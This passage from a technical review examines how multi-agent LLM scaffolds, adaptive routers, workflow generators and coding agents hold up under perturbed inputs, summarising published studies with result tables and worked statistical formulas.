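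*s* + (1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ].

When *s* is 10%, the failure rate in the example is 34.4% without a reviewer and 22.8% with one who catches half of the workers' errors. The rate is still 10% with a reviewer who catches all of them, because the first term doesn't depend on *d*.

Agents may also fail to repair the errors they notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of agent systems, including Magentic-One, whose coordinator keeps a ledger that flags when agents are looping. Agents in Magentic-One detected trouble in 41% of cases, more often than in the system it was compared with, but this didn't lead to effective responses. In the formula, *d* should therefore count only the errors that the system catches and repairs.

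A hierarchy can also make things worse by sending everything through one hand-off. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents, for example by dropping, delaying or corrupting them. Under these faults, hierarchical teams succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks, almost the same as chains (3.3%), while a multi-agent design they call "Flat" succeeded on 53.0%.

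Nearly all of that advantage appeared when the fault affected evidence being sent to the agent that verifies or decides. The Flat design gave that agent another way to get the same information. When the fault occurred earlier, in a request for action or a tool's result, the designs differed by less than 1 point. These results and those of Huang and colleagues are both consistent with a second source being important, though they seem to contradict each other. MAD's judge had another debater's answer, while the hierarchical teams here had no other way to get the missing evidence.

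Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that restoring evidence from another route failed when the same fault had reached every route. This is normally the case when the original input is misleading. As with "trasy", a coordinator that shares the specialists' misreading has nothing to flag. It may do better if it reads the text correctly, or if the text contains a contradiction it can point out. Otherwise, it needs information from outside the prompt.

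Yu, Lu and colleagues tested a way to choose which agent should receive outside information. They ran the same question with and without an error and had a judge model score how much each agent's input and output changed. From these scores they estimated how strongly each agent passes errors on, then chained the estimates together to predict the effect on the final answer. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects. They used a related calculation to find the agent whose work had deteriorated more than the errors it received could explain. Giving that agent documents retrieved for the original question raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens.

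## Task division that drops part of the question

A scaffold can also perturb a question that arrives intact, because the specialists never see anything the coordinator leaves out of the subtasks.

Dividing a task can help when there is a lot of material. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) argues that models reason less well over long inputs, and that splitting a task across separate calls keeps the longest single input short. But subagents can't see the main agent's context, so the main agent has to pass on everything they need.

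Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much a scaffold loses when it drops part of the question. Six models from early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) each answered 2,617 questions under four procedures. The revised version of October 2026 analyses the 60,112 responses that remained after exclusions.

The simplest procedure is a single call. In the second, called ReAct, one agent alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the third, which the study calls multi-agent, one agent answers, a critic checks the answer for bias, flattery, unsafe content and factual errors, and the first agent can then revise its answer once. The fourth is map-reduce, a form of hierarchy. One call splits the question into sub-questions, separate worker calls answer them, and a last call combines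 the answers.

The four benchmarks measure safety, but each defines a "safe" response differently. TruthfulQA uses multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions, and BBQ tests for social bias. The sycophancy questions test whether a model gives in to a user's stated opinions, and XSTest/OR-Bench tests whether it refuses the right requests. The table shows the share of safe responses for a single call and the percentage-point change under each scaffold.

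| Benchmark | Questions | Single call | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| BBQ | 800 | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | 500 | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Across all four benchmarks, map-reduce lowers the share of safe responses by 7.3 points, or one extra failure in every 14 questions. ReAct and the critic each lower it by only 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance for treating procedures as equivalent. But the critic's average loss is small only because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy nearly cancel a large loss on BBQ.

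### One question through map-reduce

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) pairs passages that lack the information needed to answer a question with versions that supply it. In one item, new members of a book club meet two organisers, aged 78 and 22. The question is who was forgetful, and the options are the two organisers and some version of "cannot be determined". Given only this information, the last option is correct.

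Map-reduce lets the model choose its own sub-questions. On BBQ, the model typically separates analysing the passage from answering the question. Suppose one worker receives the passage and is asked what information it gives about the organisers, while another is asked, "Which organiser was forgetful, the 78-year-old or the 22-year-old?" The first can correctly report that the passage gives only their ages. The second has neither the passage nor the option "cannot be determined", and its question seems to require choosing one of the two people. It may rely on the stereotype and name the 78-year-old.

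The last call receives the original question with all its options, so it could still answer correctly. But it also receives a worker's answer that names a person, and it may adopt that answer.

Gringras traced the prompts to see where the options disappeared and found option markers in 75 of 150 prompts to the call that splits the question, but in only 8 of 423 prompts to the workers. DeepSeek's rate of stereotyped answers on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 2.7% with a single call to 28.9% with map-reduce.

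On TruthfulQA, a worker without the answer options has to recall the answer instead of recognising it in a list. DeepSeek lost 37.8 points on this benchmark and Opus lost 24.7.

Part of the measured loss comes from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, it couldn't read 5.7% of Opus's map-reduce responses and 0.3% of its single-call responses. Opus loses 14.7 points if unreadable answers count as failures, and 10.7 if they are left out.

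### Longer reasoning with the options kept

Map-reduce also makes the model write more before it answers, which could itself be harmful. To test this, Gringras gave five models 200 questions from TruthfulQA, BBQ and a test of factual knowledge about AI. The models received each complete question, including the options, in a single call that also asked them to reason at length.

| Model | Change with longer reasoning (points) | Change with map-reduce (points) |
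|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +5.5 | −10.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +2.5 | −13.5 |
| Llama 4 | +1.2 | −5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.4 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.4 | −30.0 |

The two columns use different single-call baselines, and only the first leaves out unreadable answers. These differences could matter for Llama, whose map-reduce loss is 11 questions, but hardly for DeepSeek, which lost 60. Longer reasoning is therefore an unlikely cause of the losses. But this control doesn't split the question, so it can't separate the effect of missing options from other effects of splitting.

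### Passing the options on

A more direct test keeps map-reduce but gives the answer options to every worker. The March 2026 version of the study reports these scores on samples from TruthfulQA and BBQ:

| Model | Single call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 89% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.5% | 61.5% | 74.5% | 73% |
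| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 45.9% | 65.5% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 67.7% | 73.5% | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 74.3% | 69.3% | 66.0% | None |

Giving workers the options cuts the average loss across the five models from 16.4 points to 6.9, a reduction of a little under 60%. The estimates for individual models are rough. GPT-5.2's, for example, has a 95% interval from 20% to 58%. Llama lost little to begin with and scored even lower when its workers had the options.

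Some of the remaining loss may come from splitting the question, and some from other missing text, since a worker can have the answer options but not the passage. Gringras originally used the recovered share to break down the overall 7.3-point loss, but the revised version omits this breakdown because the test covers only two of the four benchmarks.

A small comparison suggests that sending workers the whole question helps more. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce scored 28 points below a single call. A map-reduce chain whose workers did see the original question, built with the widely used LangChain framework, scored only 4 points below it. The gap between the two programs is 12 questions, but they may differ in other ways too.

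In the March version, Gringras also relied on an experiment in which map-reduce and a single call scored about the same when both used the same question format, multiple-choice or open-ended. The revised version clarifies that every call in that experiment received the full question, including any options, so the experiment didn't test the effect of removing the options. Gringras took the similar scores as evidence that the change of format explained the main result, but they are better evidence that extra calls do little harm when nothing is missing from their prompts.

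### When a critic encourages caution

Missing options can't explain the critic's 7.6-point loss on BBQ, because that scaffold passes on the full question. The loss comes entirely from questions with a clear answer:

| BBQ questions | Single call | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answer in the passage | 84.9% | 67.9% |
| Ambiguous passage | 96.8% | 98.6% |

In the clear version of the book-club item, the 78-year-old greets everyone eagerly, while the 22-year-old can't remember some members' names. The first agent correctly answers that the 22-year-old was forgetful. A critic told to look for bias may object to any answer that links a person's age to a bad memory, and the agent can resolve the objection by changing its answer to "cannot be determined". On the ambiguous version, the same change corrects an answer that relied on a stereotype. Making the agent more cautious in general could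 therefore produce both changes in the table.

The critic is somewhat selective. If it changed the same share of all answers to "cannot be determined", the fall in accuracy on clear questions from 84.9% to 67.9% would imply a share of 20%. Errors on ambiguous questions would then drop from 3.2% to about 2.6%, but they actually dropped to 1.4%. But with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous questions, the critic loses about nine correct answers for each one it gains.

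BBQ includes clear questions partly to expose this kind of caution. Without them, a model that always declined to answer would look unbiased, as *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) points out. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports results on both types of question for the same reason when it tests methods for reducing bias. Gringras's critic would look like a modest improvement if it were measured only on ambiguous questions.

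In a further experiment, six models answered 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions, either in a single call or through one of three four-call chains. The chains differed only in how strongly they told the model to check for bias (on BBQ) or misconceptions (on TruthfulQA). Gringras's blog post about the early results, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gives "analyse for biases" and "rigorously reconsider" as examples of the wording.

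On BBQ, average accuracy was about 92% with a single call and with the mildest chain, but 83% with the strongest chain. Opus lost 2.3 points under the strongest instructions, and Mistral lost 22.0. Across the six models, the share of clear questions answered with "unknown" rose from 9.4% to 31.6%, which fits well with the explanation that the models became more cautious.

The strongest instructions had the opposite effect on TruthfulQA, raising average accuracy from 86% to 93%. Its wrong options are often popular misconceptions, so a warning about misconceptions steers the model toward the right answer. The mildest chain made no difference on average, but it raised Llama's score from 69.0% to 79.3%. Extra calls may therefore sometimes help without strong instructions. Gringras also notes that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mentioning bias from the effect of demanding a stricter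 decision in general.

Adding another agent may limit the damage. In a test on 150 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, a bias checker wrongly overturned 29 answers, and an adjudicator restored 26 of them without introducing new errors. The three-agent system scored 88.7%, compared with 80.7% without the adjudicator.

### Checking what each call received

Gringras nearly reported a false result because of a similar omission. In a test of three commercial and open-source agent frameworks, the program that loaded the BBQ questions left out the answer options, so the models could never choose "unknown". The resulting scores made it look as if the frameworks greatly increased bias, and Gringras found the mistake only by reading the prompts.

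Researchers comparing scaffolds need to record the exact text sent in every model call. They can search these records for the question, the passage and the options, then rerun the scaffold with the full question added to each worker's prompt. If most of the difference between scaffolds disappears, that part came from missing text, and a scaffold with the same structure could avoid it.

Leaving text out can also be deliberate and useful, as with the debate critic that hadn't read the false passage. The sycophancy results may show a similar benefit. Under map-reduce, Llama resisted the user's opinion on 35.8% of questions when its sub-questions didn't mention the user's politics, values or opinions, but on only 12.4% when they did. The two groups contained different questions, sorted after the fact by what Llama had written, so the omission may not have caused the difference.

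Sending every worker the full question also exposes all of them to any misleading typo or false claim in it. A robustness test should therefore run the scaffold with both full and divided questions, on clean and perturbed inputs, to see whether the added text helps more than any shared errors hurt.

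## Scaffolds that choose their own procedure

Map-reduce splits every question, including short ones that a single call would answer correctly. An adaptive scaffold could leave those questions whole and keep debates and votes for the questions that need them. Such scaffolds come in three forms:

- A controller starts with one procedure and changes it in response to intermediate results, as the meta-adaptive scaffold in the banking study does.
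- A router picks a procedure for each question from a fixed list, such as one call, a vote or a debate.
- A generator writes a new workflow (a scaffold laid out as a graph of steps) for each family of tasks or each question.

Controllers and routers overlap, because many routers make a few cheap calls and compare the answers before they choose.

### Whether a reworded task gets the same workflow

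In *RobustFlow*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether generators write the same workflow when a task's wording changes. They took 1,255 tasks from six benchmarks in programming, mathematics and question answering, and made five variants of each. One is a paraphrase, one adds a requirement, and three contain light, moderate or heavy noise. The noise replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps random words, at rates from 20% to 80%, but leaves the parts the task depends on unchanged. Five co-authors checked the variants by hand. The full set has 7,530 instructions and 31,889 workflows.

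Two scores measure how alike a pair of workflows is. Both start by matching steps with similar descriptions. The step-order score then finds the largest number of matched steps, *l*, that come in the same order in both workflows. If the workflows have *a* and *b* steps, the score works out as

2*l* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose the original instruction produces four steps: write code, test it, repair it, format the answer. A paraphrase produces write, repair, test, format. At most three steps keep their order (write, test and format, for example), so the score is 6/8 = 0.75. If the paraphrase instead only leaves out the formatting step, the score is 6/7 ≈ 0.86.

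The dependency score compares pairs of steps in which one leads to the other, directly or through other steps. The original chain has six such pairs. Swapping two steps reverses one pair and gives a score of 0.83, while dropping the last step loses three pairs and gives 0.67. The two scores therefore rank the size of the two changes differently. Neither score depends on whether the new workflow works.

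Xu and colleagues compared four generators. AFlow searches for one workflow to serve a whole family of tasks. ScoreFlow uses a trained model to write a workflow for each question, as does RobustFlow, their own system. They ran the fourth, Flow, on only the two programming benchmarks. For the other three, the table averages both similarity scores over all six benchmarks:

| Compared with the original instruction | AFlow | ScoreFlow | RobustFlow |
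|---|---|---|---|
| Same instruction again | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Extra requirement | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Light noise | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Moderate noise | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Heavy noise | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The first row is the baseline for the others. AFlow's workflows differ a lot even when the instruction stays the same and the temperature is 0. Paraphrasing lowers similarity by a further 0.11 for AFlow, 0.08 for ScoreFlow and 0.09 for RobustFlow, so the three are about equally sensitive to it. RobustFlow leads ScoreFlow by 0.16 on repeated instructions and by 0.15 on paraphrases, so its advantage on paraphrases comes almost entirely from being more repeatable in general. RobustFlow also resists noise better, as light noise lowers its similarity by only 0.08, compared with 0.21 for ScoreFlow.

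The row for extra requirements is harder to interpret, because a new requirement can justify changing the workflow. Adding one sensible step to a four-step workflow would lower the step-order score to 0.89.

### Why AFlow recovers under heavy noise

AFlow's similarity is lowest under light noise and then rises as the noise gets heavier. Based on this pattern of scores, Xu and colleagues suggest that a heavily garbled instruction gives AFlow little detail to work with, so it falls back on a generic workflow for that kind of task.

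It could also explain why AFlow scores higher under heavy noise (0.65) than on repeated clean instructions (0.60). If its workflows for clean instructions are all variations on the generic one, any two of them would differ by both sets of variations, but each would differ from the generic workflow by only its own set.

High similarity can therefore be a sign that a generator's output does not depend on the instruction. A generator that returned the same workflow for every task would score 1.0 in every row.

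### Training for stability and what it costs

RobustFlow's generator learns in two stages. In the first, it trains on instructions paired with good workflows. Xu and colleagues write several variants of each instruction and pair them all with the same workflow, so that the generator learns to disregard the wording.

In the second stage, the model writes several workflows for every variant of a task. A program merges identical workflows, counts how often each occurs, and scores each one by running it, for example against software tests. The best-scoring workflow becomes the preferred example for all the variants, and frequency breaks ties. Lower-ranked workflows become examples to avoid. The model trains on these preferences, and the cycle repeats.

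An experiment on MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, separates the effects of the stages:

| Training | Step-order score | Dependency score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.58 | 71.3% |
| First stage only | 0.66 | 0.66 | 83.9% |
| Second stage only | 0.76 | 0.79 | 75.1% |
| First stage, then preferences based only on execution scores | 0.49 | 0.53 | 86.8% |
| Both stages | 0.88 | 0.85 | 81.9% |

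The most accurate version is less stable than all the others, including the untrained model. RobustFlow's full training makes the workflows much more alike, but the solve rate is 4.9 points lower than the most accurate version's.

RobustFlow also scores lower than another generator on clean programming and question-answering tasks. Its score of 87.79 is 6.92 points below that of FlowReasoner, which also writes a workflow for each question. Xu and colleagues suggest that some rival systems tend to produce compact workflows that do well on standard tests but leave out checks and error handling. RobustFlow's workflows do take nearly twice as many tokens to run as ScoreFlow's (6,035 against 3,199). The main accuracy comparison uses only clean instructions, so it doesn't test whether the extra steps improve accuracy when an instruction is damaged.

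A stable workflow doesn't guarantee a stable answer. A scaffold could choose the same steps for the misspelt baker problem as for the clean one, but the first step could still misread "trasy" and pass the error on. The answer can also stay the same when the workflow changes, since a single call and a five-way vote can both return 18.

### How much perfect routing would add

Routing decisions are easier to judge than workflows, because researchers can run every procedure on every question and see which choices would have been right. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, did this with two small open models. (This is not the Hu who studied debate over retrieved documents.)

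They compared a single call, a vote of three samples, and a debate in which two agents answer, criticise each other and revise before a moderator decides. The questions came from GSM8K and MuSiQue, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several passages. Perfect routing counts a question as solved if any of the three procedures solves it.

| Benchmark and model | Single call | Vote of three | Debate | Perfect routing |
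|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% | 57.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% |

Every procedure could generate up to 960 tokens per question, but use varied widely. On MuSiQue, Llama's median output was 9 tokens for a single call, 26 for the vote and 518 for the debate. Every call also included the passages, about 2,000 input tokens that don't count toward the limit. The debate makes seven calls, so it processed about seven times as many tokens in total as a single call.

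Perfect routing beats the best fixed procedure by about 14 points on MuSiQue. Some of that gap is luck that no router could exploit, because even two identical runs solve different questions. In Yu and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, about 8.6% of correct answers turn wrong on a repeat run, and a similar number of wrong answers turn right. At 79% accuracy, picking the correct answer whenever either of two runs produced it would therefore add 0.79 × 8.6% ≈ 6.8 points to a single run's score. Hu and colleagues don't report such a baseline, so it's unclear how much of the 14 points a very good router could recover.

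The study's best simple router takes three votes and starts a debate only if all three answers differ. Compared with the best fixed procedure, it raises accuracy on MuSiQue from 43.7% to 45.0% for Llama and from 49.0% to 50.7% for Ministral. The gain is 1.3 points for Llama (four of 300 questions; 95% interval −3.7 to 5.3) and 1.7 points for Ministral (five of 300; 95% interval −1.7 to 4.0).

This router never uses the single call, so the fairest comparison is with a router that always chooses correctly between voting and debate. Perfect choices would add 12.3 points for Llama and 9.0 for Ministral, and this router achieves 11% and 19% of those gains. Routers that also used the lengths of the question and its passages did no better, perhaps because 300 questions are too few to train them on.

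### What disagreement between votes reveals

Splitting Llama's MuSiQue results by how far the votes agreed helps explain the small gain. The last two columns follow from the published counts and percentages.

| Three votes | Questions | Wrong answers that debate fixed | Correct answers that debate lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 of 61 | 18 of 66 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 of 56 | 17 of 43 |
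| All differ | 74 | 16 of 62 | 2 of 12 |

Disagreement among the votes mainly shows how many correct answers debate could spoil, not which errors it can fix, since debate fixed about a quarter of the wrong answers in every row. When all three votes differ, the vote is right on only 12 of 74 questions, so debate has few correct answers to spoil.

Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement predicts where debate is safe, but not where it is useful. Debate is safe there only in the sense that there are few correct answers to lose. With Ministral, debate overturned about half of the correct answers in three-way splits, a higher share than when the votes agreed.

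The router also skips debate on 31 of the 47 questions that debate fixed for Llama, because at least two votes agreed on each one. The paper's abstract describes these 31 as unanimous but wrong, although only 17 were unanimous.

To find such cases, Hu and colleagues asked Llama for one reason why each of its unanimous answers might be wrong, then told it to change or keep the answer. It changed all 127 answers, including the 66 correct ones. They acknowledge that the format of the prompt may have caused the changes, so the result isn't good evidence that the model changes its answer whenever it is challenged.

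### iMAD and ARMOR-MAD

Two other systems have larger reported gains. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) also uses self-criticism, but doesn't let the model decide whether to change its answer. In a single call, the model answers the question, argues against its answer and states its confidence in both. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as the number of hedging words, and a small neural network uses them to determine whether to start a debate. The network was trained on two datasets that aren't among the test benchmarks.

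The table shows the results with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last column counts the questions that a single call, a debate or both got right.

| Benchmark | Single call | Always debate | iMAD | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 76.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 93.7% |
| OKVQA (images) | 88.3% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 93.2% |
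| VQA-v2 (images) | 77.5% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 86.7% |
| ScienceQA (images) | 86.0% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 93.9% |

On GSM8K, iMAD closes 8.4 points of the 14-point gap between always debating and choosing perfectly when to debate. On the other five benchmarks, it beats constant debate by an average of only 0.4 points. The GSM8K gain also depends heavily on the model, falling to 0.6 points with GPT-5 nano and 0.8 with Qwen 3.0. The single-call score of 71.3% is suspiciously low, since the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.3% on a GSM8K sample in Hu and colleagues' study. Some of the errors that debate corrected may therefore have been easy ones.

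The savings are more consistent. Averaged over the six benchmarks, iMAD with Gemini uses 64% fewer tokens than constant debate and is slightly more accurate.

*ARMOR-MAD* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) combines a router with a controller. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus) answer independently, and the system skips the debate if they agree enough. Otherwise they debate for up to three rounds, stopping as soon as all three agree. The final step gives no weight to answers whose text differs too much from the others.

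The paper describes sufficient agreement as two models out of three, but its threshold is 0.67, slightly more than two thirds, so a program that applied it literally would require all three to agree. The results fit that stricter rule better, since 25% of MMLU questions went to debate. Under the two-out-of-three rule, a question would go to debate only if the three models chose three different options out of four, which strong models would rarely do.

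ARMOR-MAD scores higher than a fixed debate among the same models, by 2.0 points on the hardest MATH problems, 7.5 on GSM8K, and 5.5 on both MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. Each benchmark has 200 questions, so these gains are 4 to 15 questions. Fixed debate wasn't always the strongest alternative, and ARMOR-MAD leads the best other procedure on each benchmark by only 1.0 to 2.5 points. These leads are close to the gain from Hu and colleagues' simple rule and to most of iMAD's gains over constant debate.

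All three routing studies tested on unperturbed benchmark questions. Their results show how well routers choose on clean text, where signals such as agreement and hedging are probably most reliable.

### When the router misreads the question

A router that skips debate when sampled answers agree can be misled by a typo that affects all the samples. In the earlier voting example, the typo in the baker problem cut the share of samples that gave the correct answer, 18, from 60% to 35% and raised the share that gave 48 from 25% to 45%. Suppose the router takes three samples, and the remaining wrong answers are too scattered to agree. On the clean problem, all three samples give 18 with probability 0.60³ = 0.216 and 48 with probability 0.25³ = 0.016, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. On the misspelt problem, the probabilities are 0.35³ = 0.043 and 0.45³ = 0.091, so a unanimous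 answer is right only 32% of the time, but the router would still skip the debate.

Differences in format can have the opposite effect. When Niu and Zhang didn't require a structured final answer, ARMOR-MAD's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96.5% to 89.5%. They explain that models can appear to disagree when they write the same number differently. A perturbation that changed how models write their answers could cause unnecessary debates in the same way.

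Routers that use features of the question are more directly exposed to perturbations. iMAD's features include the question's first word, its length and two readability scores. A question that begins "Hwo many" would no longer count as a "how" question, although changing one of 41 features may not alter the decision.

The best evidence on perturbed inputs comes from routers that choose between models rather than between procedures. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) reports that adding mathematical or coding keywords to other queries, such as writing and role-play, redirected an average of 98% of them from a weaker model to a stronger one.

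Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, made five variants of each question, ranging from typos to full paraphrases and irrelevant additions. They counted how often a router sent a variant to the same model as the original. When the router was a language model choosing among 11 models from written descriptions, it made the same choice for about 60% of variants. Typos disrupted it about as much as paraphrases.

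Routers that chose whichever model had done best on the most similar known questions were less reliable. With pools of specialists, they were accurate on clean questions but fell to near-random accuracy on the variants. The specialists were artificial, and in most pools their expertise didn't overlap, so a wrong choice usually meant a wrong answer. Real models overlap more, and Huot and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker with them.

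As a measure of routers, consistency has the same weakness that workflow similarity has for generators. A router that always picks the same model is perfectly consistent, and one that picks at random from *N* models still agrees with itself 1/*N* of the time. In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found low consistency among commercial routers and several academic ones. RouteLLM, which ranked first, chooses between only two models, so it would match its original choice half the time by chance.

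An inconsistent choice also does little harm if the models are about equally good. In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of perturbations on the accuracy of a router that uses simple text patterns. Misspellings, substituted words, restructured sentences and paraphrases lowered its average accuracy from 76.43% to 75.62%. They scored each chosen model on its answer to the original question, so the 0.81-point loss comes only from worse choices of model. The loss is small in absolute terms, but it is more than a quarter of the router's gain over always using the best single model, which would have scored 73.50%.

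Researchers could separate routing errors from answering errors for scaffolds too. They would run every procedure on the clean and perturbed versions of each question, then score the perturbed version using the answer from the procedure the router chose for the clean one. Any accuracy this restores was lost through routing, and the rest of the drop between clean and perturbed questions comes from the procedures.

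## Coding agents on rewritten repositories

A coding agent works on a repository, the collection of files that make up a program. It can search the files, run tests and correct its mistakes before it submits a fix, and this feedback might protect it from perturbations. But it first has to find the faulty code, often by searching for words from the bug report, and a perturbation can direct that search to the wrong code.

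In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code around real bugs without changing what the programs do, then compared how two scaffolds performed on the rewritten code.

### The same program in different code

The study uses 14 transformations. Nine rewrite existing code and five add code that has no effect. Three of them are easy to show on an invented fragment:

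```python
if tries < limit:
    log("upload failed")
else:
    stop()
```

The If Else Switcher reverses the condition and swaps the two branches:

```python
if not (tries < limit):
    stop()
else:
    log("upload failed")
```

The String Literal Splitter turns `"upload failed"` into `"upload" + " failed"`. The program still logs the same message, but an agent that searches the files for "upload failed" no longer finds this line.

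Dead String Assignment plants a decoy. It puts a word that the agent may search for into a function that has nothing to do with the bug:

```python
def draw_menu():
    tmp = "upload"
    show(menu)
```

Nothing reads `tmp`, so the menu works as before, but a search for "upload" now returns this function too. A related transformation adds a method with a plausible name and a body that never runs.

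These perturbations preserve meaning only if the program still behaves the same, which is hard to guarantee across a repository. For example, swapping the two sides of `a + b` is safe for numbers but not for strings, so the software makes the swap only when it can infer the types. Each variant combines three randomly chosen transformations and can contain thousands of changes. Mahmud and colleagues also had to limit the changes, for instance to five decoy keywords per transformation, because otherwise agents often noticed the rewriting and restored the original files.

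### Two scaffolds, four models and 54 tasks

The simpler scaffold, mini-SWE agent, runs one agent with one tool, the command line. Everything the agent reads and writes stays in a single growing context. The scaffold is flat in the same loose sense as the single agent in the Google and MIT study.

OpenCode has 13 tools, including separate ones for searching, editing and web browsing. Its main agent can hand work to subagents, each with its own context and permitted tools. This makes OpenCode the closer of the two to a hierarchical scaffold, although it may not have used subagents in every run.

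Each scaffold ran with Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, all at temperature 1.0. Of the 54 tasks, 28 came from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software issues. A fix counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests.

Mahmud and colleagues chose tasks that Opus had already solved in their original form, so success rates start high and have more room to fall than to rise. The same rewriting might therefore change scores on the full benchmarks by a different amount.

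### Why a new variant is worth more than a repeat

An agent can fail on a rewritten task because the rewriting made the task harder or because the run was unlucky. To separate the two, Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants. This took 2,160 runs for each pairing of scaffold and model, or 17,280 in total. The repeated runs on the original give a background failure rate, which the Bonn voting study lacked.

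Running each variant only once is the best use of a fixed number of runs when the study wants to estimate the agent's average chance of solving a variant. Let *p* be its chance of solving a particular variant, with mean μ and variance σ² across all variants. A single run adds noise with variance *p*(1 − *p*), as a single vote does, and ν is the average of this variance over the variants.

If the agent runs *K* times on one variant, the share of successes varies by σ² + ν/*K*. Averaging over *N* independent variants divides this by *N*. With *R* = *N* × *K* runs in total, the variance of the estimate is

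(σ² + ν/*K*)/*N* = (*K*σ² + ν)/*R*.

The ν term depends only on the total number of runs. The σ² term grows with *K*, so one run per variant gives the most precise estimate. Repeating a variant averages out only the randomness in the agent's runs, while a run on a new variant also averages out differences in difficulty between variants.

For example, suppose an agent solves half of the variants with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. Then μ is 0.7, σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.17. Twenty runs could be divided in several ways:

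| Variants | Runs on each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 20 | 22.0 |

However, one run per variant can't show how much the variants differ. Even if the agent solved every variant with probability 0.7, the standard error would be 10.2 points and the results would look the same. A small average loss could therefore mean slight damage from every variant or severe damage from a few. Repeating some of the variants would distinguish these cases.

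### Small losses on average

Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of scaffold, model and benchmark. The largest loss was 6.7 points. In six combinations, the 95% interval for the loss excluded zero; chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one such result. These intervals reflect only run-to-run variation on the chosen tasks, so they don't show how the agents would do on other tasks.

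| Benchmark | Scaffold | Original | Rewritten | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.05% | 87.71% | 1.34 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.20% | 79.32% | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.35% | 74.47% | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.33% | 75.68% | 3.65 |

The simpler scaffold's performance drops less on both benchmarks, but OpenCode still solves more of the rewritten tasks on SWE-bench Pro. Someone who only wanted the most fixes there would choose OpenCode.

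Results for single tasks are too noisy to show much. With 20 runs per condition, a success rate has to change by about 25 percentage points before the interval for the change excludes zero. Only 14 of 432 comparisons met that threshold, fewer than the roughly 22 expected by chance at a nominal 5% error rate. Taken together, though, the comparisons point to a real effect, since success rates fell in 144 and rose in 79.

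Three of the 26 tasks account for about two thirds of the 6.7-point loss for Opus with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. On one of them, the success rate fell by 50 points. On the other 23 tasks, it fell by about 2.5 points on average.

### Is the simpler scaffold more robust?

Mahmud and colleagues describe the simpler scaffold as consistently more robust, but they give no interval or significance test for the difference between the scaffolds. If every task were equally hard, the published success rates would imply a standard error for that difference of roughly 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.9 on SWE-bench Pro. The true standard errors are lower, because agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Even if they were half these estimates, the difference of 0.54 points on Verified would be less than one standard error, and the difference of 1.77 points on Pro would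 be about 1.9 standard errors.

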